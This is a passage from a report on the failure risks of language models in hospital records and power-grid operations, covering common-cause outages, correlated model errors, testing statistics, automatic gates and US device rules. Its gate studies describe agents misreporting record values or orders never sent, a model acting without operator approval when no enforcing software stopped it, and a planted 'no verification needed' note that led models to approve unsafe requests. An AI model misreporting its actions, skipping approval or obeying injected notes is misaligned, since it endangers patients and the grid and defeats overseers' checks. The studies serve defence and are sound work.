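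The team also tested faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger preference for the best action, but none of these caused the decline. Restricting the AI operators to small changes prevented it, but performance settled at about −970,000. That is far better than −4.5 million and far worse than the roughly −15,000 reached with a few unrestricted AI operators.

These results provide little direct evidence about LLMs. The simulated AI doesn't read or write text, and it picks actions by the same formula as the other agents. A human with an equally wide range of options would behave identically in the model, so the decline comes from large random mistakes, not anything specific to AI. The model also contains no individual lines that can overload, so it cannot produce a cascade. The team also couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model on which they based theirs.

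RAND's article for general readers refers to thousands of simulations of "a working power grid", but the cases in the paper add up to about 1,500 runs of an abstract game. The article also suggests that operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves, whereas the paper found that those operators helped to stabilise the system. The simulations are still a reason to limit the size of any change a single automated operator can make. They may understate the danger, because each simulated operator errs independently, while real ones that share a supplier could all make the same mistake at once.

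### Protections that work without the LLM

The table lists LLM errors that could start or worsen a cascade, based on how the two blackouts developed and on the errors described in earlier sections. The tests in those sections did not measure how often LLMs would make these errors in a live control room.

| LLM error | Possible effect | Protection that does not rely on the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Omits an outage from a summary | The operator approves a second outage or leaves too much power on the remaining lines | Contingency analysis in the EMS, if its model has the correct breaker positions |
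| Gives the wrong limit for a line | The line runs too hot and sags | Relays, which disconnect the line after a fault but push its power onto others |
| Attributes alarms to a harmless cause | The operator misses the period in which redispatch would have worked | Automatic load shedding, but only after frequency or voltage has fallen |
| Recommends a remedy that is too weak | The operator waits for it to work while more lines fail | The rule requiring a return to N-1 security, if someone enforces it |
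| Drafts a wrong relay setting | The relay trips a healthy line or misses a fault | Backup relays, and engineers' tests of the setting before use |

In 2003, AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in power transfers to relieve the Star-South Canton line. The Task Force later found that even this unusually large cut would have had little effect, because most of the power on the line was serving local customers. An LLM might well suggest the same step, since reducing transfers is a normal response to an overload.

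Relays are the most independent protection. They measure current and voltage locally and can trip in under a tenth of a second, so a misleading summary has no effect on them. But they are designed mainly to protect equipment, not to maintain supply, and Sammis-Star shows that a correctly working relay can spread a cascade. They also follow settings that people enter. In Spain, many generators' protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid. A utility that let an LLM draft such settings without independent tests would weaken the protection it needs when the LLM is wrong.

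Automatic load shedding also acts without the LLM, when frequency or voltage falls below a set level. It helped some of the islands survive in 2003. Northern Ohio had little of it, and most of that responded to low frequency, which was not the problem before the cascade. Shedding triggered by low voltage, which some other regions already used, might have acted in time. In Spain and Portugal, the automatic systems reacted to the falling frequency but could not correct the high voltage that had caused it.

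Operating limits work earlier than either, by keeping enough spare capacity for the next failure. They include line ratings, voltage ranges and caps on how quickly a power plant can change its output. If ordinary software enforces a limit, an operator can't exceed it on an LLM's bad advice. If operators only look the limit up, it is much less independent of the LLM. In 2003 FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 MVA for the Sammis-Star line, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076 MVA. An LLM could have quoted either number accurately from a company's documents, but the companies would still have disagreed about when the line was in danger.

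Neither blackout investigation attributes an outage to an LLM, nor do the published accounts of the tools at PJM, the California ISO and EPRI. Verdantix's *AI In Grid Operations* notes that the use of AI for autonomous real-time control remains limited, so any such outages have probably been rare. They could also be hard to recognise. Relay records would show which line tripped and when, but not that a summary had omitted a maintenance outage that morning. After the 2003 blackout, investigators could work out what FirstEnergy's operators had believed because the control room recorded its phone calls. To find an LLM's part in a future blackout, investigators would also need the text that the operators had read.

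## Failures shared by many sites at once

Several hospitals or control rooms can fail together without affecting one another if they all depend on the same record system, model or software update. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a cascade, by contrast, one failed power line pushes its power onto the next. Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, classes a cascade as an intrinsic dependency, in which the state of one component affects another. Separating the components can stop a cascade, but it doesn't help against a common cause that has already reached all of them.

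### Why a second checker may add little

Suppose two programs check every drug order, and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. The standard beta-factor model instead assumes that a fraction β of each checker's failures comes from a shared cause, which makes both fail at once:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is each checker's total failure rate. If p is 1% and β is 10%, the shared part is 0.1% and the independent part is 0.9% squared, or 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent checkers.

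| Checkers, each failing 1% of the time | Chance that all fail together |
|---|---|
| Two, independent | 0.010% |
| Two, β = 10% | 0.108% |
| Three, β = 10% | 0.100% |
| Two, β = 2% | 0.030% |

Adding a third checker barely helps, because the shared cause makes it fail too. Making the two checkers less alike helps much more. The values of β are illustrative, since engineers have little operating data for estimating β for software.

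### How many hospitals share a supplier

Three vendors supply the electronic health record (EHR) systems used by about 80% of American acute-care hospitals. TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* gives their 2025 shares as 43.7% for Epic, 21.9% for Oracle Health and 14.7% for MEDITECH. Epic's hospitals are larger than average, so it has 56.9% of the beds, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Only two large health systems chose a new EHR for all their hospitals in 2025, and both chose Epic.

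Market shares for the language models in these systems are harder to establish, because hospitals often get a model inside another company's product. OpenAI alone supplied the models for both the Epic summaries tested in San Diego and Penda's AI Consult in Nairobi. *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* (Lowden and Pye, 2026) reports that the NHS in England agreed in 2026 to give Microsoft 365 Copilot to half a million clinicians and support staff.

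A database fault can disrupt every hospital that shares an EHR installation, but it need not affect hospitals that run separate installations of the same product. Several US federal agencies share a single Oracle Health system. In 2025 a database problem disrupted all six Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centres that used it, along with 26 community clinics, according to Healthcare IT News' *VA's Oracle Health EHR experiences new widespread outage*. The problem also affected the Department of Defense and the Coast Guard.

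### When the service stops

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its Falcon software to millions of Windows computers at once. The computers crashed, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used scans of hospitals' internet addresses that were already under way to look for signs of ransomware attacks. It counted a disruption when far fewer of a hospital's addresses answered than usual, or when the hospital's FHIR connection stopped responding.

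By this measure, the update disrupted 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). The team examined 1,098 affected services and judged that 239 dealt directly with patient care, including access to records, scans and fetal monitors. More than half of the services were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. About 58% of the disruptions found by scanning addresses ended within six hours, and 8% lasted more than two days.

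The FHIR connections of 299 hospitals stopped sending data. An LLM that reads charts through FHIR would have lost access to them at those hospitals, even if the model was working normally.

The scans covered only organisations that use Epic. They could not show what happened inside the hospitals, some of which may have had workarounds, and they did not measure harm to patients. Some hospitals noticed nothing, but ABC News' *Tech outage halts surgeries, medical treatments across the US* describes a 73-year-old man in Kentucky whose open-heart surgery was postponed a few hours before it was due.

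A hospital that had listed only its clinical software suppliers would have missed its dependence on CrowdStrike's Falcon, which is security software, not an EHR or a language model.

A Microsoft outage that began on the afternoon of 12 November 2026 lasted almost 24 hours and affected email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic to its email service. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft ran two gateway systems, which it described as "independent and heterogeneous", so that services could move from one to the other. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams moved to the gateway that also handled email, where nearly 14% of capacity was already out of service.

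The load from peak American traffic triggered the defect. Microsoft's systems sent the failed servers' traffic to the remaining ones, which had the same defect. Within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The outage was therefore both a common-cause failure and a cascade. A routine move between backup systems had helped to start it.

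OpenAI's and Anthropic's connectors to Microsoft 365 also returned errors. A hospital that kept ChatGPT or Claude as a backup for Copilot could have found that neither Copilot nor the backup could reliably search its email, because both needed data from Microsoft 365.

GPs, pharmacies and ambulance services in Britain reported problems during the Microsoft outage. The GMB union said that staff taking emergency calls could not pass on patients' details in the usual way (The Straits Times, *Microsoft ‘deeply sorry’ as outage triggers global chaos*), but that urgent interventions appeared to be safe (Búsqueda, *La falla mundial de Microsoft afecta a hospitales*, 2026). Ireland's health service reported no effect at first (The Irish Times, *HSE services affected as global Microsoft outage hits Ireland*, 2026). The reported harm to health care came mainly from the loss of email and messaging,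 not from the loss of AI.

### Updates that change a model's behaviour

A supplier can also change a model while the service keeps running. Hospital software usually requests a model by name. If the name refers to the latest version, the supplier can replace the model without the hospital noticing. A hospital can often choose a fixed version instead, but when the supplier retires it, every customer still using it has to switch by the same date. Either way, prompts that staff refined on the old model will run on a new one.

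The new model may be worse at a particular task. When Rojas and colleagues tested models without a solver, GPT-5.5 made larger errors than its predecessor on the 118-bus network.

A small rise in errors is hard to detect at a single site. Suppose 300 organisations each use Epic's software to produce 1,000 chart summaries a day, and an update adds one serious omission per 1,000 summaries. There would be 300 more faulty summaries every day, but only one at each organisation, where staff would probably treat it as an isolated mistake.

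Releasing updates gradually protects best against faults that appear immediately. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers as soon as they installed it, so a trial on a small group would probably have exposed the problem. Microsoft released its faulty fix gradually, in July, and saw no trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests had used different traffic and mostly weaker machines, but the defect was worse on newer ones. By November, the normal tools for undoing an update could not quickly remove the fix.

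A model update could have a similar hidden fault that appears only with very long charts or a rarely used drug. Hospitals therefore need to retest the model after each change and keep monitoring it afterwards. A hospital that runs an open model on its own server, as Saint-Luc does, can decide when to change it but also has to maintain it.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies protects a hospital less than it might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared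 with 13% for random choices.

Errors matched more often between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Replacing two mediocre models with two better ones should therefore reduce the number of errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may match.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are plausible enough that people choose them too. The effect on a hospital is the same whatever the cause. The 60% figure measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both had failed, so it isn't a value of β, which depends on how often they fail together.

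*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Fifteen models that erred independently and were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed on about one in 60. Fifteen independent models that were each wrong half the time would all fail on only about one question in 33,000. These were legal questions, and the rate may differ for drug doses or grid procedures, but the result is a strong reason not to treat agreement between models as proof. This also applies to the five models that agreed in the GridMind outage test.

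Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Stanford's checking method should be less vulnerable because its judge works from the chart and not from memory alone, but the judge and the model it checks can still misread the same note. A program that compares the dose in a summary with the dose in the prescription record would not have that weakness, though both methods would repeat an error in the record itself.

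### The case for one good supplier

A single well-maintained system can be more reliable than many weak local ones. A large supplier can afford to have engineers on duty at all hours and can fix a security flaw for all its customers at once. Before the 2025 outage, the VA noted that its shared EHR had gone more than 200 days without one.

Local systems also fail often. Hospitals in the lower North Island of New Zealand lost clinical systems for at least six hours in January 2026, days after an outage of more than 12 hours in the country's south. RNZ's *Health NZ confirms another major tech outage* (2026) quotes a staff email about "a gap in knowledge around who is on-call". Hospitals in Auckland and Northland had an outage of about 12 hours, which a union blamed on cuts to IT staff, according to Otago Daily Times' *Massive IT outage at North Island hospitals blamed on govt cuts*. Health NZ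 said that care continued safely in both cases. A national agency runs all these hospitals, so the outages are better evidence of the effect of poor maintenance than of any drawback of having many suppliers.

Moving many hospitals to one more reliable supplier can reduce total downtime, but it also means they all lose service at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own system, which is down for 40 hours a year at random times, for a total of 4,000 hours. Moving to one supplier that is down for 10 hours a year would cut the total to 1,000. But with separate systems, usually no more than one or two hospitals are down at any moment, and their neighbours can take urgent patients. With the single supplier, all 100 are down at the same time. The single supplier is still the better choice if each hospital can manage without its neighbours' help for those 10 hours, which depends on its fallback.

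### Paper charts and manual switching

If a hospital loses only its language model, clinicians can still read the chart and write their own notes. Losing the EHR is much more disruptive, because staff must follow downtime procedures, recording orders and doses on paper and entering them into the computer later. During the Auckland outage, staff received a memo with instructions to use whiteboards, take extra care with handwritten labels on blood tubes, and expect laboratory results by telephone and pneumatic tube.

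Paper can't replace every function of electronic records during an outage. When a network failure hit more than 12 Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2026, one surgical patient could not move to a recovery centre because staff could not complete the electronic documents, according to WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026). Without the record, staff also have difficulty finding out which medicines a patient has taken, especially if the patient is too ill to list them. A printout or read-only copy helps if it doesn't depend on the system that failed.

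Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared for downtime, which earlier research links to more medical errors. Some hospitals do rehearse for it. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* that the University of Mississippi Medical Center closed all 35 of its clinics after a ransomware attack in February 2026 but kept its emergency rooms open, with doctors who had practiced working without computers. Rehearsing for a few hours of downtime may not be enough, since *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful attack on a hospital at more than 24 days.

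On the grid, relays keep working if the control room loses its software. Operators can telephone power plants with instructions and send crews to open or close breakers by hand. They cannot work through thousands of possible failures on paper, so they use cautious limits that engineers calculated beforehand, which leave more capacity unused.

Language models could weaken these fallbacks by reducing everyday practice. A doctor who started work with automatic summaries may rarely have had to piece together a ten-year history from old notes. An operator who always asks a chatbot for procedures may not know where to find them in the manual. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, because the scribe and summary studies described earlier did not test how clinicians performed after losing the tool. Hospitals and utilities could measure it by switching the model off during drills and timing the work.

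### When hospitals and the grid depend on each other

Hospitals have backup generators because they cannot treat patients safely without electricity. A generator can power essential equipment during a blackout until its fuel runs out. Spain took 16 hours to restore supply after its 2025 blackout, and a hospital may need fuel deliveries in a longer one.

A hospital's backup generator powers only the hospital, but a language model in a distant data centre also needs power at the data centre and along the network connecting the two. Data centres have their own generators, but some telecommunications equipment has only batteries for backup. During a power cut, a hospital could therefore keep its ventilators running but lose its scribe and chart summaries. Running the model on the hospital's own server avoids this dependency if the generator also powers the server and its cooling.

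Grid operators in turn rely on communications links with power plants, substations and neighbouring control rooms. Many utilities own private networks for this, and the CIP standards have kept most cloud services out of their control systems. An outage like Microsoft's would therefore be more likely to stop a utility's email or a chatbot like PJM's than the utility's EMS.

The two dependencies could reinforce each other after a blackout. If telephone networks ran out of battery power, grid operators would find it harder to coordinate restarting the grid, and hospitals would need their generators longer. Neither the CrowdStrike outage nor the Microsoft outage is known to have caused a blackout. A utility can reduce the risk further by keeping radios and printed restart procedures that work without the public network or the cloud.

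## Automatic checks, testing before use and monitoring afterwards

Paper charts and manual switching limit the harm after a system has failed. Hospitals and utilities can also look for failures earlier by testing a model before anyone relies on it, putting a gate (an automatic check that a proposed action must pass before it takes effect) between the model and the record or the grid, and monitoring the model while it runs.

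### Why benchmark scores don't carry over to a chat window

A benchmark measures performance on a fixed list of tasks, which suits Stanford's automations because their prompts and data are fixed. For each automation, the team builds a test set of real patients, the relevant dates, the prompt and the answer experts consider right.

Testing before use works much less well for ChatEHR's chat window, because clinicians can ask anything. Shah and colleagues chose models partly by their results on MedHELM, a framework that covers 121 medical tasks. Once the chat window was in use, the team sorted clinicians' questions into 849 clusters of tasks. Only ten of the twenty most common tasks matched one in MedHELM, so the hospital could have learned little from a good score about how a model would handle the other ten.

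A benchmark can also pass a run in which the agent skipped a necessary step. MedAgentBench's grader checks an agent's orders but not whether the agent looked at the laboratory result first. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) deleted that lookup from 38 correct runs, and the grader accepted all 38. The same flaw occurred naturally in 9 of 587 accepted runs by two open models. In each, the agent rightly placed no order but had never retrieved the result that justified the decision. An agent that routinely did this would also place no order for a patient who needed one.

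### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital runs *n* test cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate the hospital can't rule out with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

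Engineers who build safety equipment, such as a system that shuts down an overheating boiler, work to targets of this size. IEC 61508, the general international standard for such equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that acts only rarely, each level caps the probability that it fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed must be below | Clean trials needed to show this by testing alone |
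|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

For equipment in frequent or continuous use, the caps apply per hour. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this by testing one unit would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. Engineers therefore rely largely on failure records for the components, analysis of the design and strict rules for developing software. An LLM has no components with known failure rates, so more of the evidence has to come from testing.

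The best MedAgentBench score described earlier, 98%, means one failure in fifty tasks. That rate alone would place it in SIL 1, the least demanding level. GPT-5.5's score of 46% on the longer PhysicianBench tasks is too low for any level. The comparison is rough, since many benchmark failures would harm nobody and the standard requires much more than a low failure rate.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant for transmission operators in 1,416 runs, none of which broke its safety rules. If the runs were independent, the rule would put the violation rate below about 0.2%. But there were only 118 different tasks, each run twelve times across four models. Counting each task once raises the bound to 2.5%. Mylonas and colleagues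 caution that their figures describe the benchmark, not live operation.

The count of clean trials starts again from zero when the model is updated. If a hospital completes 30,000 clean trials and the supplier then replaces the model, those trials tested a model that the hospital no longer uses.

A utility can't collect trials by letting an agent experiment on a live grid. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* announced Stormbreaker, a test environment for LLMs and agents in power systems and OT, developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It extends Mjölnir, an earlier platform that the department designed to help utilities and their suppliers assess the security and reliability of AI models. Stormbreaker adds dynamic testing, which matters for agents because each action changes the situation the agent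 faces next. Sandia National Laboratories is working on a related project, STAISYS, which tests AI in simulations of energy infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. Simulations let engineers repeat a rare emergency thousands of times, but the trials are representative only if the simulated data contains the same faults as real utilities' data.

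### How a gate reduces the testing needed

Suppose 3,000 trials without a dangerous order show that an agent proposes one at most once in 1,000 cases. Suppose also that a gate catches all 300 dangerous orders that testers planted, so it misses at most 1 in 100. The agent and gate together would let through at most 1 dangerous order in 100,000 cases. Showing that rate by testing the agent alone would take 300,000 trials without a dangerous order.

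The multiplication is valid only if the gate catches the agent's own mistakes as often as it catches planted ones. It will catch them less often if the same wrong data causes both the agent and the gate to err.

### LLM judges of clinical actions

A gate can use another LLM to judge each proposed action. Ghafouri tested this approach by taking 193 correct MedAgentBench runs and making 416 altered copies, each with one planted fault. Six open LLMs then judged the correct and faulty versions separately. She also wrote a conventional program that checks each run against fixed rules, such as whether the dose follows from the laboratory result.

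| Planted fault | Number | Caught by the rule-based checker | Caught by a majority of the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Agent misreports a value from the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
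| Agent reports an order it never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the faults. For every type of fault except misreported values, at least one of them caught every case, so the faults that both missed must all be misreported values. They missed about a dozen of these, or one in five. Clinicians also find plausible but wrong numbers hard to spot in summaries.

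When the judges were given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell correct runs from faulty ones with the same answer. When they were also given the agent's requests and the EHR's replies, false alarms fell to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching misreported values. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations from judges that had called a run safe. Nine of these mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record, but the judge had still passed the run.

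Medical training did not help. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Those five also caught all 12 faults that Ghafouri rated most dangerous, but by the exact form of the rule of three, no misses in 12 is compatible with a miss rate as high as 22%. Using more judges added little because their errors overlapped.

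False alarms could make such a gate hard to use. Ghafouri calculates that if one run in 100 contained a fault, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. The checker's false alarm rate is unknown, because she kept a correct run only if the checker had already passed it. The study used short tasks in one simulated EHR, with a single fault in each altered run. She used fixed rules to rate how dangerous each fault was, and no clinician reviewed the ratings.

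### Gates that read the same wrong data

Some grid designs use a physics simulation to check the actions an LLM proposes. TwinGridShield, for example, tests every proposed action on a simulated copy of the network before releasing it. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, argues that such a check adds little if it uses the same measurements as the agent.

Xia studied a simulated local network with 26 solar plants. When a plant exports more power, the voltage around it rises, and that voltage must stay below 1.05 per unit. When a group of plants requests higher exports, an agent proposes an answer and the gate simulates the result. The agent and the gate both rely on an estimate of the network's voltages, which depends partly on data the plants send through their suppliers' cloud services. An attacker who controls that data can make the voltages look lower than they are.

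Suppose the true voltage is 1.045, the false data lowers the estimate to 1.035, and the request would raise the voltage by 0.012. The simulation predicts 1.047 and approves the request, but the real voltage would reach 1.057. Bad-data detection software compares each reading with what the others imply, but local networks have few other sensors near the plants, so the estimate shifts to fit the false readings and the discrepancy stays small.

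Xia's alternative uses readings from four smart meters that are near the plants and outside the attacker's control. It adds the predicted rise to the measured voltage instead of to the estimated voltage. In the example this gives 1.057, so the gate rejects the request. It can then apply a quarter or half of the request and check that the voltage rises as predicted.

Xia tested the gates on 1,654 cases, all close to the limit.

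| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Recalculation from the plants' own voltage readings | 82% | 18% |
| Comparison of four smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculation from four smart meters, with a trial step | 3% | 22% |

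Stricter limits did little to make up for a lack of independent data. With a 1% margin, the gate rejected every safe request and still approved more than a fifth of the unsafe ones. Even the smart meters worked well only when the gate recalculated the result from their readings. When the gate only compared the readings with the estimate, the attacker could keep the difference within the meters' normal error.

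The 3% figure applies to attacks designed against the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker adapt to the new one. The attacker reported that the plants were already near full output, so the simulation predicted almost no rise and 87% of unsafe requests got through. Xia prevented this by calculating the rise from the limits the operator had set for each plant instead of its reported output. The best remaining attack succeeded 20% of the time, which is the more realistic figure for a well-informed attacker.

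Errors in the utility's own records were also harder to catch than the original attack. When the records listed a plant on the wrong phase (one of the network's three conductors), the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the new gate approved 12%. The smart meters could not fully correct this, because the utility took their phase labels from the same records.

Xia also tested three Claude models as the agent. Under attack, they usually read the smart meters without being told to, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation. But when the request data contained a note that no verification was needed, two of the models approved a total of three unsafe requests, all of which were blocked by a gate outside the model.

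An automatic check in a hospital can fail in the same way. If a nurse enters a child's weight in pounds and the record stores it as kilograms, an agent using that weight will calculate too high a dose, and a program that repeats the calculation will get the same result. Weighing the child again would reveal the error.

Gates can also enforce simpler rules. Mylonas and colleagues tested a simulation of the Greek transmission network in which ordinary software allowed only approved tools, limited the number of steps and blocked any action with side effects until the operator approved it. The software also inserted every number in the answer directly from the solver or database. These rules held in every run and took at most 16 milliseconds per request to enforce. Without this software, the same model acted without waiting for approval in all 45 runs that required it.

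But the rules cannot detect whether the model requested the right number. In 11 of 310 runs, the model chose the wrong tool or input, for instance by reporting solar output when the operator had asked about wind. The test also used a program as the operator that approved every proposal, so the results do not show how often a person would have stopped a bad one.

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) describes a gate for a chain of three AI agents that forecast demand, estimate voltages and dispatch equipment on a simulated rural network. The gate compares the agents' messages with one another, with measurements and with a model of the grid, and repairs unsafe actions. Over 16 simulated days of planted errors, no voltage left its permitted range. However, simpler detectors with the same repair step did almost as well. A filter that adjusted every action without trying to detect errors also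 prevented all violations, but it cut renewable output by 50.0 MWh, compared with 32.7 MWh for GridAnchor. GridAnchor missed most messages that were internally consistent but out of date.

None of these gates has been through a trial on a working grid or in a live patient record.

### Monitoring after launch at Stanford

Shah and colleagues monitor ChatEHR for system integrity, performance and impact. To check system integrity, meaning that the software runs properly, the team logs response times, errors and the number of records processed. It also periodically re-extracts the data for some test patients and compares it with the original copy. This can reveal that a search has stopped finding certain notes, even if no program has reported an error.

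Performance means the accuracy of the output. For automations, clinicians record whether they agree with a result, and the team adds their verdicts to the test set. Clinicians agreed with one automation on 81% of the patients it had flagged as possibly suitable for hospice care. That figure does not cover suitable patients the automation missed, and finding them would require reviewing a sample of unflagged patients.

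Impact means that the output changes what staff do. Twenty percent of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable for hospice care were referred. An automation can therefore be accurate but have little effect on care.

When a supplier updates or retires a model, the team reruns the test set for each automation that uses it. This is a sound response to the silent changes described earlier, but the number of test cases limits what it can detect. By the rule of three, a new model that passes all 300 cases in a test set could still fail in up to 1% of real cases.

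The chat window is harder to monitor because it has no fixed test set. Users can mark an answer with a thumb up or down, but only about 5% of the 1,075 regular users do. Two-thirds of their marks are positive, but a thumb up may only mean that the user noticed nothing wrong. Users approved of 72.6% of the answers that summarised a patient's history, although half the summaries Stanford sampled had two or more unsupported claims. The team also scores a random sample of conversations, which is more reliable because it doesn't depend on users noticing and reporting errors.

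### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms in Britain have to produce one. It breaks a broad claim of safety into smaller claims, which reviewers can then challenge separately. A hospital might set out the argument for an agent that drafts potassium orders like this:

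| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads only the right patient's results | The server limits its access to one chart | Staff opened the wrong chart |
| The dose matches the result | A separate program recalculates it | The result is out of date or belongs to someone else |
| No order takes effect without approval | The server accepts only drafts from the agent | Someone later widens the agent's permissions |
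| Clinicians notice wrong drafts | A trial with planted errors | Clinicians become less careful as errors become rarer |
| The hospital notices if the model gets worse | Tests after every update | The test set is too small or lacks unusual patients |

Laying out the argument this way shows which claims rest on weak evidence. Here, the server can enforce the limits on access and drafts, but the claim about clinicians depends on behaviour that few hospitals have measured.

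The published evaluations of Stanford's ChatEHR and the Greek system contain much of the evidence a safety case would need, but neither is set out as one. Stanford's leaders approved the wider launch of ChatEHR after seeing the error rates from the pilot, but Shah and colleagues do not name an error rate that would have stopped it, which a safety case would normally have to do. It is unclear whether anyone has published a complete safety case for an LLM in a hospital record or a grid control room. Suppliers may have confidential ones that outside experts can't challenge.

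## Rules and oversight for language models in hospital records

England requires hospitals and their software suppliers to write safety cases. The United States and the European Union regulate hospital software mainly through medical device law, which covers some uses of an LLM and not others, usually depending on the purpose the maker gives the product. The same model can therefore go without review when it writes up a consultation but need a regulator's approval when it suggests a diagnosis.

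### When American law treats software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress narrowed that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
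- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's chart or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely mainly on the software.

A company whose product is a device generally has to give the FDA evidence before selling it and report deaths and serious injuries afterwards. A company whose product is exempt has neither duty. Companies decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, and they do not have to tell the FDA.

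The fourth condition is hard to apply to LLMs. A doctor can check a recommendation against a linked note, but an explanation written by the model may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The condition also concerns the maker's intention, so a maker can meet it without showing that doctors check the recommendations.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the third condition. Its 2022 guidance exempted software that offered a list of treatment options but not software that offered only one, according to Hooper Lundy. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that such limits had no basis in the statute. The FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option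 is "clinically appropriate", if the software meets the other conditions. The agency does not define that phrase, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes.

The missing definition matters because a model can misdiagnose a patient. An agent that wrongly diagnosed Addison's disease, as one did in the PhysicianBench run, could present fludrocortisone as the only appropriate drug for replacing aldosterone, even if the patient was making enough of it herself.

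Software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from established data such as blood pressure and smoking history can be exempt, but it is still a regulated device if it predicts an imminent event, according to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after issuing the new guidance, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

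### Where the five uses fall

Scribes and chart summaries mostly depend on a different part of the Cures Act, which exempts software that stores or displays records without interpreting them for diagnosis or treatment. A summary that lists kidney results in date order fits that description. If it also flags possible early kidney failure, it is interpreting the results and would need to qualify as decision support to be exempt.

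**Message drafts** go to a clinician first, which keeps them close to the exemption. Software that sends medical advice straight to patients falls outside it, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. In California, a clinic that sends patients clinical information written by generative AI must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read the message first.

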